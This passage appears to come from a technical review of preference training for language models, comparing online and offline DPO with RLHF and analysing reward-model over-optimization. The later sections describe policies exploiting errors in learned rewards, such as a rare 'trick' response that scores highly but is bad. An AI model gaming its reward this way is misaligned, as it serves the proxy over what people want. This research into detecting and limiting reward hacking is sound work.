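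The second half had less support. Among the offline runs, accuracy in classifying the original pairs had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote the best responses but classified those pairs correctly less than half the time.

A policy can get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. Suppose the reference policy writes the winner and the loser of a pair 10% of the time each, and training lowers the winner to 1% and the loser to 0.01%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, and h is 4.6, close to the target of 5. But the responses outside the pair have gone from 80% of the policy's output to 99%, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on their quality. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the winning responses in the dataset fell in all their runs, and fell most in the offline ones.

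In an online run, a bad response that gains probability soon appears in a sampled pair, where the proxy can rank it lower. The pairs also change with the policy, so the policy never trains on one set of pairs long enough to classify them well. Even the online policies ranked their own samples no better than chance. An optimal policy would rank them almost perfectly, so all these policies were far from the exact optimisation that the equivalence theorems assume.

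The test shows that a policy can become a better classifier without writing better, but it does not show whether a more accurate proxy would have produced a better online policy.

### Imitating the winner, and larger policies

IPO and DPO are contrastive losses, which raise the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one. To test the fourth hypothesis, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that ignores the loser and raises the probability of the winner. Online training still did better on two of three datasets. On the third, Chat Arena, online and offline training did about equally well, with offline slightly ahead at high KL divergence.

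With this loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as the online run, so the damage from shuffling depended on the loss. That makes sense, because imitating a good response raises its probability whether or not the policy already writes it, while a contrastive loss may lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

The fifth hypothesis was that the gap would disappear in larger models. The researchers trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and kept the proxy at its original size. As the policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly, while the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed much faster on two of three tasks.

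Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is fundamental. The last two experiments weaken the part of that conclusion that rests on the order of the pairs, because with a simpler loss or a larger policy, the order mattered less and having the right pairs mattered more. This is little help to a developer, though, because the right pairs come from an online run.

### A replication and a dispute

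Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison on summaries, using Pythia models, and tried to remove the remaining differences. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons, and online and offline training both used the DPO loss with the same settings. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 responses per prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. They tuned offline DPO at length, and it scored well above earlier published results. Online DPO still did better in GPT-4o evaluations. Extra training didn't explain the gap, since a second pass of offline DPO helped less than a round of online DPO from the same point.

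The advantage of online DPO depended on the data. When all the comparisons were between samples from the starting model, online DPO from that model only matched offline DPO, because it mostly relabelled the same kind of responses. A round of online DPO starting from the finished offline policy still improved performance.

Swamy and colleagues use the data processing inequality to argue that the policy's own samples are not valuable in themselves. The shuffling test doesn't contradict them, because it shows that the benefit comes from training, not from new evidence. But it doesn't explain why the reward model's guesses are good enough to train on.

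### How good the learned reward has to be

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that Tang and colleagues overlooked the quality of the reward model. They labelled a public dataset with a gold reward model and trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For online training, they used three rounds of iterative DPO. In each round, the policy wrote several responses per prompt, and a learned reward model picked the best and worst for the next round of DPO.

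They also tried a method that doesn't sample from the policy. They used the learned reward model to replace each hard label in the original pairs with a probability, such as an 80% chance that one response is preferred, and trained DPO on a mixture of the hard labels and these probabilities. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the data. The lower rows show the same experiment with some labels flipped at random.

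| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with soft labels | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Without added noise, soft labels closed half the gap, so at least half of it could be closed without new responses. With 45% of the labels flipped, the comparisons held almost no information, and DPO barely changed the model. Iterative DPO made the model much worse, and the resulting model beat the starting model only 17% of the time. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a set magnifies the reward model's errors.

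In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a learned reward can do worse even when the labels are clean. Their gold judge was a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The starting model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts, and they paired the response the judge scored highest with another chosen at random. They then trained policies offline on these pairs, online with a reward model learned from the pairs, and online with the gold judge. The table shows how often each policy beat its starting model.

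| Starting model | Offline DPO | Online, learned reward | Online, gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 70.5% | 57.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 81.7% | 52.9% | 85.7% |

Tang and colleagues left out this measurement. The online runs used a different loss from DPO. Offline training with the same loss as the online runs reached 70.2% and 77.1%, so training online with the gold judge added about eight points at both sizes.

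The results in the middle column contradict those of both earlier experiments. During those runs the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which they trained simply, without trying to improve it. The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on how well the reward model judges new responses, since sampling does not guarantee that it judges them well.

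*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) varies the number of true scores used to train models that predict protein structures. Each score, between 0 and 1, measures how accurate a prediction is. On one test protein, offline DPO reached 0.55–0.57 whether it had 100, 500 or 1,000 scored samples. Online DPO was no better with 100 but reached 0.71 with 1,000. Both methods had the same number of scored samples, so the gain came from scoring samples from the model as it improved.

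### Refreshing the samples, or only the reference

If light shuffling does no harm, a developer shouldn't need to collect new samples at every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, chat prompts and an existing reward model. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after fully online DPO. When the sampling model was updated only every ten steps, the win rate was 81.6%.

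However, these runs did not all use the same evidence. The reward model had been trained on data from outside the experiment, so each new score gave the online policy another judgement from the original source. The policies also learned to write longer responses, which this reward model tends to favour.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) closed a similar gap without new samples. With each of three losses, models trained online had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of models trained offline. The researchers then modified offline training by replacing the reference policy after each step with the policy from one step earlier. When computing the loss, they also clipped the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy to between 0.22 and 4.48. With these changes, offline training matched online training.

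Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. The ordinary online runs also updated it, while the ordinary offline runs kept it fixed, so this difference, rather than the source of the responses, may explain part of the original gap. It can't explain Tang and colleagues' result, because they used the same fixed reference for online and offline training. Updating the reference also changes the training objective, which no longer penalizes the policy for its total distance from the starting model.

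The method did significantly worse on the quarter of the responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline pairs should resemble the starting model's outputs.

### When a policy's own samples are the worse data

A weak model's own samples may contain nothing worth learning from. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on stored responses from other models or on the model's own samples. The same gold preference model labelled both sets of responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval after one round.

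| Starting model | Before training | Stored responses | Own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Training on its own samples improved Llama 3 three times as much as training on offline data. The same approach gave Zephyr less than half the improvement that offline data did and made Phi-2 worse, even though every pair had gold labels. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute these differences to each model's stage of training. They argue that a model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and only later benefits from refining its own.

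Results for image models also depend on the data. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures of quality. But offline training did better when the model simply imitated the preferred images, mainly because the stored images were better than the ones the model generated during training.

Developers can also combine stored responses with newly generated ones. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) generates new responses only for the prompts where they are expected to help most, and does better than purely online methods with fewer samples. After Zephyr's first round of training on stored responses, a second round on stored responses raised its win rate to 23.8%, while a second round on its own samples raised it to 33.3%.

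## Why a reward model can help without new information

In several of the experiments, online training with a learned reward beat offline training on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks the rule for judging a response is simpler than the policy for producing a good one. A network can learn a simple rule from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses the rule to train a policy, which takes a lot of computation but no more labels.

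The first version of Swamy and colleagues' paper illustrates this with a maze. A good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, and a learner can pick up that rule from comparisons of a few routes. Walking the maze requires choosing the right direction at every junction, so learning to walk it directly from comparisons requires examples from every junction. A program given the rule can find the directions by itself.

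A reward model adds no evidence about people's preferences, so its usefulness doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality. It can help because many reward functions fit a limited set of comparisons, and a learner that favours simple ones will choose well among them if the true reward is simple.

### Proper and improper learning

In learning theory, a proper learner must choose its answer from the class of functions known to contain the right one, while an improper learner may choose from a larger class. The larger class sometimes makes the computation easier, but it usually requires more data. In a typical guarantee, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Narrowing 10³⁰ policies to the 1,000 that are optimal for some simple reward would reduce the natural logarithm from 69 to 7, so about a tenth of the comparisons would be enough.

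On this account, DPO is the improper learner because it searches all the policies the network can express. RLHF first finds a simple reward function and then returns a policy that is optimal for it, so it effectively searches a much smaller set of policies.

Swamy and colleagues make this precise in a theorem. Take any set of reward functions, R_sim, and let Π(R_sim) be the set of policies that are optimal for one of them, again with β at 1 and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Suppose the policy network can express all of these optimal policies. Then fitting a reward from R_sim and optimising a policy for it gives the same result as searching Π(R_sim) directly for the policy that best explains the comparisons. The reason is that the optimal policy for a reward r satisfies

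$$\log\pi_r(y|x)=r(x,y)-\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels, so π_r fits the comparisons exactly as well as r does. The best-fitting reward therefore leads to the best-fitting policy. The earlier equivalence theorem covers the case where R_sim contains every reward function the policies can express.

The theorem holds for any R_sim, including a useless one, so it doesn't prove that RLHF needs fewer comparisons. That conclusion requires two further assumptions: that the true reward is simpler than its optimal policy, and that the reward network learns simple functions from less data than complicated ones. Without the second assumption there would be no advantage, because the same kind of network can represent as many policies as reward models. For that assumption, Swamy and colleagues rely on other research suggesting that large networks trained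 by gradient descent favour simple functions. The reward model is not explicitly restricted to R_sim.

For the first assumption, they appeal to the question of whether P equals NP. Roughly, NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, though no one has proved it. The appeal is an analogy, because even a proof would settle little about writing summaries. P versus NP concerns computing time on the hardest cases as problems grow, while the explanation concerns how many comparisons a network needs to learn ordinary human judgements.

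### Why a policy can be more complicated than its reward

An optimal policy can be harder to learn than its reward, even though the two correspond one to one, apart from a constant for each prompt. Learning the policy requires the value of each possible next token, which depends on everything that the reference policy might write afterwards.

Suppose a response has two words and earns 3 points if they rhyme and nothing otherwise. The reward is one rule for all pairs. Suppose also that the reference policy completes a rhyme half the time after "cat" but only 1% of the time after "orange", and that β is 1. The value of a first word is the logarithm of the average of e^(reward) over its continuations:

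$$\log(0.5\,e^{3}+0.5)=2.36\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log(0.01\,e^{3}+0.99)=0.17$$

The optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of "cat" against "orange" by almost nine. Each of the other possible first words also needs its own value, although the reward has no term for first words. DPO has to fit these values from the comparisons, whereas RLHF can fit the rhyming rule and then learn the values by generating text and scoring it with that rule.

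Swamy and colleagues point out that computing the reward that corresponds to a policy requires only a logarithm, but finding the policy for a given reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

### The summarization experiments

In the forum-post summary comparison described earlier, Swamy and colleagues used the same DPO loss throughout and used the reward model to pick each online pair from 25 of the policy's summaries. They trained on about 92,900 human comparisons and used GPT-4o to judge each policy's summaries against human-written ones on 600 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three training runs.

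| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With 600 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The advantage of online training is too consistent to be due to chance, but the order of the last two rows at the larger size may be due to chance.

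A judge model such as GPT-4o may happen to favor the responses that online training produces. The first version of the paper therefore also evaluated the policies without GPT-4o, using a measure based on how well they fit the human comparisons and how far they had moved from the reference policy. A round of online training improved this measure too. This is only a partial check, because Tang and colleagues found that a policy can get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them.

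In the first version, Swamy and colleagues also repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of the data. Online training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead, a wider lead than in the later results above. If their explanation is right, the lead should disappear with unlimited data, since the preference data would then determine the best policy directly. They conclude that the dataset is still much too small for that, so the steady lead fits their explanation but doesn't test it.

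### Five rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other reasons why online training might work better. They used the data processing inequality, without experiments, to reject the idea that the policy's own samples are valuable in themselves.

Another possibility is that offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The paper argues against this because the online and offline runs used the same penalty and still produced different results. But the penalty in the DPO loss acts only on responses in the training pairs, so the same formula may control the policy better when the policy has written those responses itself.

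Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Extra numbers in a Sudoku grid make it easier to solve even when the original numbers already determine the answer, and scored samples might help in the same way. If so, more scored samples should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

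Another suggested explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, but this can't be the whole cause. When the starting model had written every training pair and GPT-4o had labelled them, a further online round still raised the win rate of offline DPO from 56.8% to 65.2%. That gain was only slightly smaller than the one on the more varied human comparisons.

The experiments could not reject the remaining hypothesis, that reward models judge new responses better. They compared an ordinary reward model with two policies acting as judges, one trained by DPO and one trained on the same comparisons without a reference policy. Each judge's score was the likelihood it gave to held-out human choices, where guessing gives 0.5.

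| Judge | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

These likelihoods depend partly on the scale of the scores. But the judges' relative performance was the same when each picked the best of 25 summaries, a test where only the ranking matters. The reward model was also the best judge of summaries like those it had trained on, so better handling of unfamiliar responses cannot fully explain its lead. Swamy and colleagues attribute the lead to the reward model having a simpler function to learn.

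### Two tasks where the advantage disappears

If the advantage comes from a generation–verification gap, it should disappear on tasks without that gap. Swamy and colleagues tested this by simplifying the policy in one task and complicating the reward in another.

The simpler task was to write two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. If a summary were a single token, there would be no later tokens to plan for, and the closed form would give the best policy directly from the reward. Two-word summaries come close to that case. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. The starting model won 6.3% of its comparisons, offline DPO won 21.9%, and a further online round raised the win rate to 23.2%. That gain of 1.3 points compares with 9.6 points from a further online round on full-length summaries.

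In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. The models never saw the reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it, so judging is as hard as writing. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further online round scored 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was still room for improvement.

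Both results match the prediction, but neither test changes only the generation–verification gap, so other explanations also fit. A reward model can't recover a hidden summary from the post, so it probably scored new summaries inaccurately, and training against inaccurate scores should fail whether the policy is simple or complicated. With two-word summaries, many of the 25 samples may have been identical, leaving little difference between the best and the worst.

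The researchers also varied the size of the reward model. When it picked the best of up to 25 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. Larger reward models also didn't improve the results when a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, but using a larger model to write them did. The researchers conclude that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.

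This is indirect evidence of simplicity. The larger reward models may instead have failed to improve because the comparisons were too few or too noisy, and a larger writer may do better because it knows more and writes more fluently. Nobody measured the complexity of the reward function or of its optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest that interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks, could measure this complexity.

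### A reward with few relevant features

Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward is simpler than the policy by design. A response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on d features, of which only k matter. A reward learner can look for a solution that uses few features. The DPO policy has to learn the value of each first token, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's likely continuations. As in the rhyming example, this mixture can depend on features that don't affect the reward, so the policy loses the reward's sparsity.

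With n comparisons, the average squared errors in the learned reward gaps are of the order of

$$\frac{d}{n}\ \text{at least, for DPO}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{at most, for reward learning}$$

If d = 10,000 and k = 10, then k log d is about 92, so reward learning has an error about 109 times smaller, ignoring the unknown constants in both bounds. By the same reasoning, it can reach roughly the same accuracy with a hundredth of the comparisons.

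The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least on the order of d², which is 100 million comparisons here. With that many comparisons, the DPO error is at least about 0.0001 and the reward-learning error is at most about 0.0000009. Further bounds in the paper imply that the DPO policy falls short of the best achievable J by at least about 1, and the RLHF policy by at most about 0.1.

The advantage also requires a reward learner that uses at most k features. Finding the best ten features out of 10,000 by brute force means trying about 3 × 10³³ combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, which penalises large weights instead of counting features. Its error bound is √(k log d/n), or about 0.001 with 100 million comparisons, which is worse than the 0.0001 that DPO can reach. So the theorem shows that a simple reward can be learned from far less data, but not that an efficient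 algorithm can do so in the range where DPO's lower bound applies.

Real rewards may not be this sparse. Shi and colleagues cite research in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. If 5% of 10,000 features matter, k is 500 and the advantage falls from a factor of 109 to about 2. The proof also assumes that the part of the reward concerning the second token is known, and it doesn't directly extend to longer responses.

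Experiments tested the idea with GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of helpfulness or safety. When data were scarce, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implied reward did. This agrees with the theorem, though it doesn't show that sparsity was the cause.

### Judging without being able to write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO policy can recognise good responses without first learning to write them, so difficulty in writing them need not make it a poor judge. The policy's implied reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of writing a correct response grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy wrote a correct response once in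 a trillion attempts, the new policy could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still write a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

An experiment confirmed this on a standard hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as a policy never wrote a valid route itself, but it picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

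Having to generate responses doesn't by itself make a policy a bad judge of them. Razin and colleagues propose that a policy judges poorly because its implied reward depends more on the particular tokens than an ordinary reward model's score does. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is often similar for two texts with the same meaning. Training a policy to prefer one response can leave its score for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

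In experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models did better than implied rewards on responses that the researchers had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implied rewards did as well or better. If the true reward were simply easier to learn than the policy, we might expect ordinary reward models to do better there too.

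This result undermines Swamy and colleagues' account of why reward models are more accurate, but the second stage of RLHF is still useful. Even a model that evaluates routes perfectly has to be trained to generate good ones. Reinforcement learning can do that only if the reward differences are large enough relative to β, because the optimal policy for the implied reward at the same β is the DPO policy, which failed to generate a single valid route.

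### Learning from verdicts instead of demonstrations

Learning to judge solutions can also work better than learning to imitate them. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two learners that start from the same model. One imitates n correct solutions from an expert. The other gets true-reward labels for n of the starting model's own solutions, trains a verifier to predict those labels, and then optimises its policy against the verifier. It does not use the true reward again, so the verifier serves as a reward model fitted to fixed labels.

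Each model may write up to H tokens and earns a point for every token from the moment it reaches the correct answer. A solution that gets there after 300 of 1,000 tokens earns about 700 points, and one that never gets there earns none. The proof needs two conditions on the starting model:

- **Heterogeneity.** Its solutions to a problem must vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer. The expert has to stay fairly close to the starting model, so its solutions vary as well. An imitator has to reproduce this variety, including the slow solutions, from limited examples.
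- **Anti-concentration.** It must have a reasonable chance, c, of writing a solution that is better than its own average by a set margin. Otherwise the verdicts would contain few good solutions to learn from.

When the variation is as large as possible, every imitation method falls short of the expert by at least the order of H/√n in the worst case. The learner with verdicts falls short by at most the order of

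$$\frac{H\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{c\,n}$$

where |R| is the number of candidate verifiers and δ the allowed chance of failure. With H and n both at 10,000, the first expression is 100 points. The second is 1 point multiplied by log(|R|/δ)/c, which can be a large number if there are many candidates or good solutions are rare.

Setlur and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used the verifier to pick the best of several solutions because full reinforcement learning required too much compute. This matched imitation with about an eighth of the tokens at test time, or a sixth of the training data. Imitation did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little, partly because the verifier made mistakes. About a quarter of the correct solutions beat the average by the required margin, so c was roughly a quarter of the model's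 success rate. For problems that the model solves 1% of the time, c is about 0.0025.

Swamy and colleagues cite this work in support of their explanation, but it offers only limited support. Setlur and colleagues explicitly don't assume that verifying is easier to learn than generating. Also, one of their learners receives correct solutions and the other receives verdicts, whereas RLHF and DPO start from the same comparisons.

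### Larger models and longer tasks

The main experiments behind the generation–verification explanation used small models and one kind of writing. There is some evidence that the advantage of online training shrinks as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code, either offline with DPO or online with GRPO, a relative of PPO. When the judges picked the best of several programs, those trained online led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points at 14 billion. But the online runs received true verdicts on new outputs, so these leads include the benefit of fresh labels.

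Liu and colleagues matched the performance of online training with offline training by changing the reference policy and clipping probability ratios, and found that their method still helped at 27 billion parameters. They attribute the online advantage to a policy's own samples being closer to how people perceive probabilities, which is unrelated to simple rewards. Their result is hard to reconcile with the generation–verification explanation, because their changes did not restrict offline training to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

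Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage of a learned reward will grow on tasks that need long-range planning, such as many-turn conversations or work by AI agents, because the policy becomes more complicated there while the rule for judging the outcome may stay simple. Testing this prediction could separate the explanations, but they have not done so, and the longest responses in their experiments were 53 tokens.

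## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy at first. If training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true reward levels off and then often falls. This is called over-optimization, and it limits how much a developer can gain from a learned reward, however much computing power is available.

The reward model learns from comparisons between responses from the reference policy or a similar model, and it scores such responses fairly accurately. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common. Some score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and training reinforces both alike. As the policy moves away from the data, it produces more kinds of responses that the comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model is more likely to make large errors on these. Eventually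 most of the remaining gains in score come from overrated responses, and the true reward starts to fall.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Best-of-n sampling shows the same effect without any training. The policy writes n responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. The winner's true reward is then, on average, half its score. With 100 responses, the winner has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. A larger n widens the gap between score and true reward, but the true reward keeps rising because it remains half the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for normally distributed errors and conclude that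 a fall in true reward requires errors of another kind.

Even a rare error in the learned reward, if it is large, can cause optimization to lower the true reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that gives it a learned reward of 10, although its true reward is −2.

| n | Chance that the trick appears | Winner's average score | Winner's true reward | Winner's true reward if the trick didn't exist |
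|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −0.42 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10.00 | −2.00 | 2.72 |

Whenever the sample contains the trick, the trick gets the highest score. Yet on the reference policy's ordinary output, it raises the reward model's mean squared error only from 1 to 1.14, so a standard accuracy test would hardly reveal it.

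For reinforcement learning, a short calculation shows when the true reward turns down. The closed form gives the best policy for a score r̂. As the penalty β weakens, the average true reward of that policy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r^*,\hat r)$$

where the covariance is over the responses that the current policy writes. The true reward rises as long as better responses tend to get higher scores among those responses, and it falls once that relation reverses.

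If the policy trains on the true reward, r̂ equals r* and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. Likewise, when an experiment uses the same gold model to train and evaluate the policy, the gold score can't fall unless the optimiser breaks down. In best-of-n sampling, it can't fall because extra candidates can't lower the maximum. But the gold model may be wrong about what people want, just as a checker may be wrong about which answers are correct, and this error would not show up in its score.

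### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 family, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

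Two curves fitted the results. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the KL penalty). Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero.

| Method | Gold score | Peak at d = | Height of the peak | Back to zero at d = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
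| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at e², or about 7.4, times. A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 responses, however, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

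Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score over one pass, but a single pass through 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

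The paper prints some of the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the winner was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a passage about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A person would probably prefer the sponge, and the experiment can't measure over-optimization that also raises the gold score.

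### A plateau and a fall

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a policy with KL divergence K that learned from M comparisons can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

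where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they reveal nothing about any others. The best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so extra comparisons help very slowly. If p is 1, then 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raise the limit by 37%.

They tested the formula on that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve fitted significantly better. Curves in M or √M fitted far worse in every case.

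The proof also separates two problems that usually occur together, a plateau in true reward and a fall in it. Its proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, which for an unseen response is the overall mean. A policy's average score under this proxy equals its average true reward, however hard the policy optimises, so the gain levels off but never reverses. A shortage of evidence alone therefore explains only the plateau. The fall comes from reward models that give high scores without the evidence to justify them. More cautious scoring could prevent the fall, but raising the plateau requires new evidence.

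### DPO also over-optimizes

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of the penalty β. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell for all three losses. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

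Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to policies that fit the comparisons but favour unseen responses, as in the four-response example. When they trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions, it came to give substantial probability to other sequences with each of the three losses.

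Stopping training early would help if a developer knew when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not have the best win rate.

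### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The usual protection against over-optimizing a learned reward is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked only as early stopping. Policies trained with the penalty stopped moving away from the initial policy sooner, but their gold scores at any given KL divergence were no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found the penalty more useful than an entropy bonus. A well-tuned KL penalty kept training stable, but the result was sensitive to the penalty's strength.

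In the earlier example, with β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the trick's probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling. The policy then uses the trick 89% of the time, and its average true reward is −1.67. A stronger penalty suppresses the trick but also the real improvements, so even the best β gives an average true reward of only 0.29.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a penalty that is harsher on rare responses, the χ²-divergence. Its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by

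$$\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This factor grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In the example with β at 1, the policy uses the trick about 1% of the time and reaches an average true reward of 0.67. With a well-chosen β it reaches about 1.1. (Best-of-100 did better still, with 1.41, because it uses only the order of the scores and ignores how far the trick is ahead.)

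The theory explains why more sampling can hurt. Suppose the reward model has mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N against a target policy is at most of the order of

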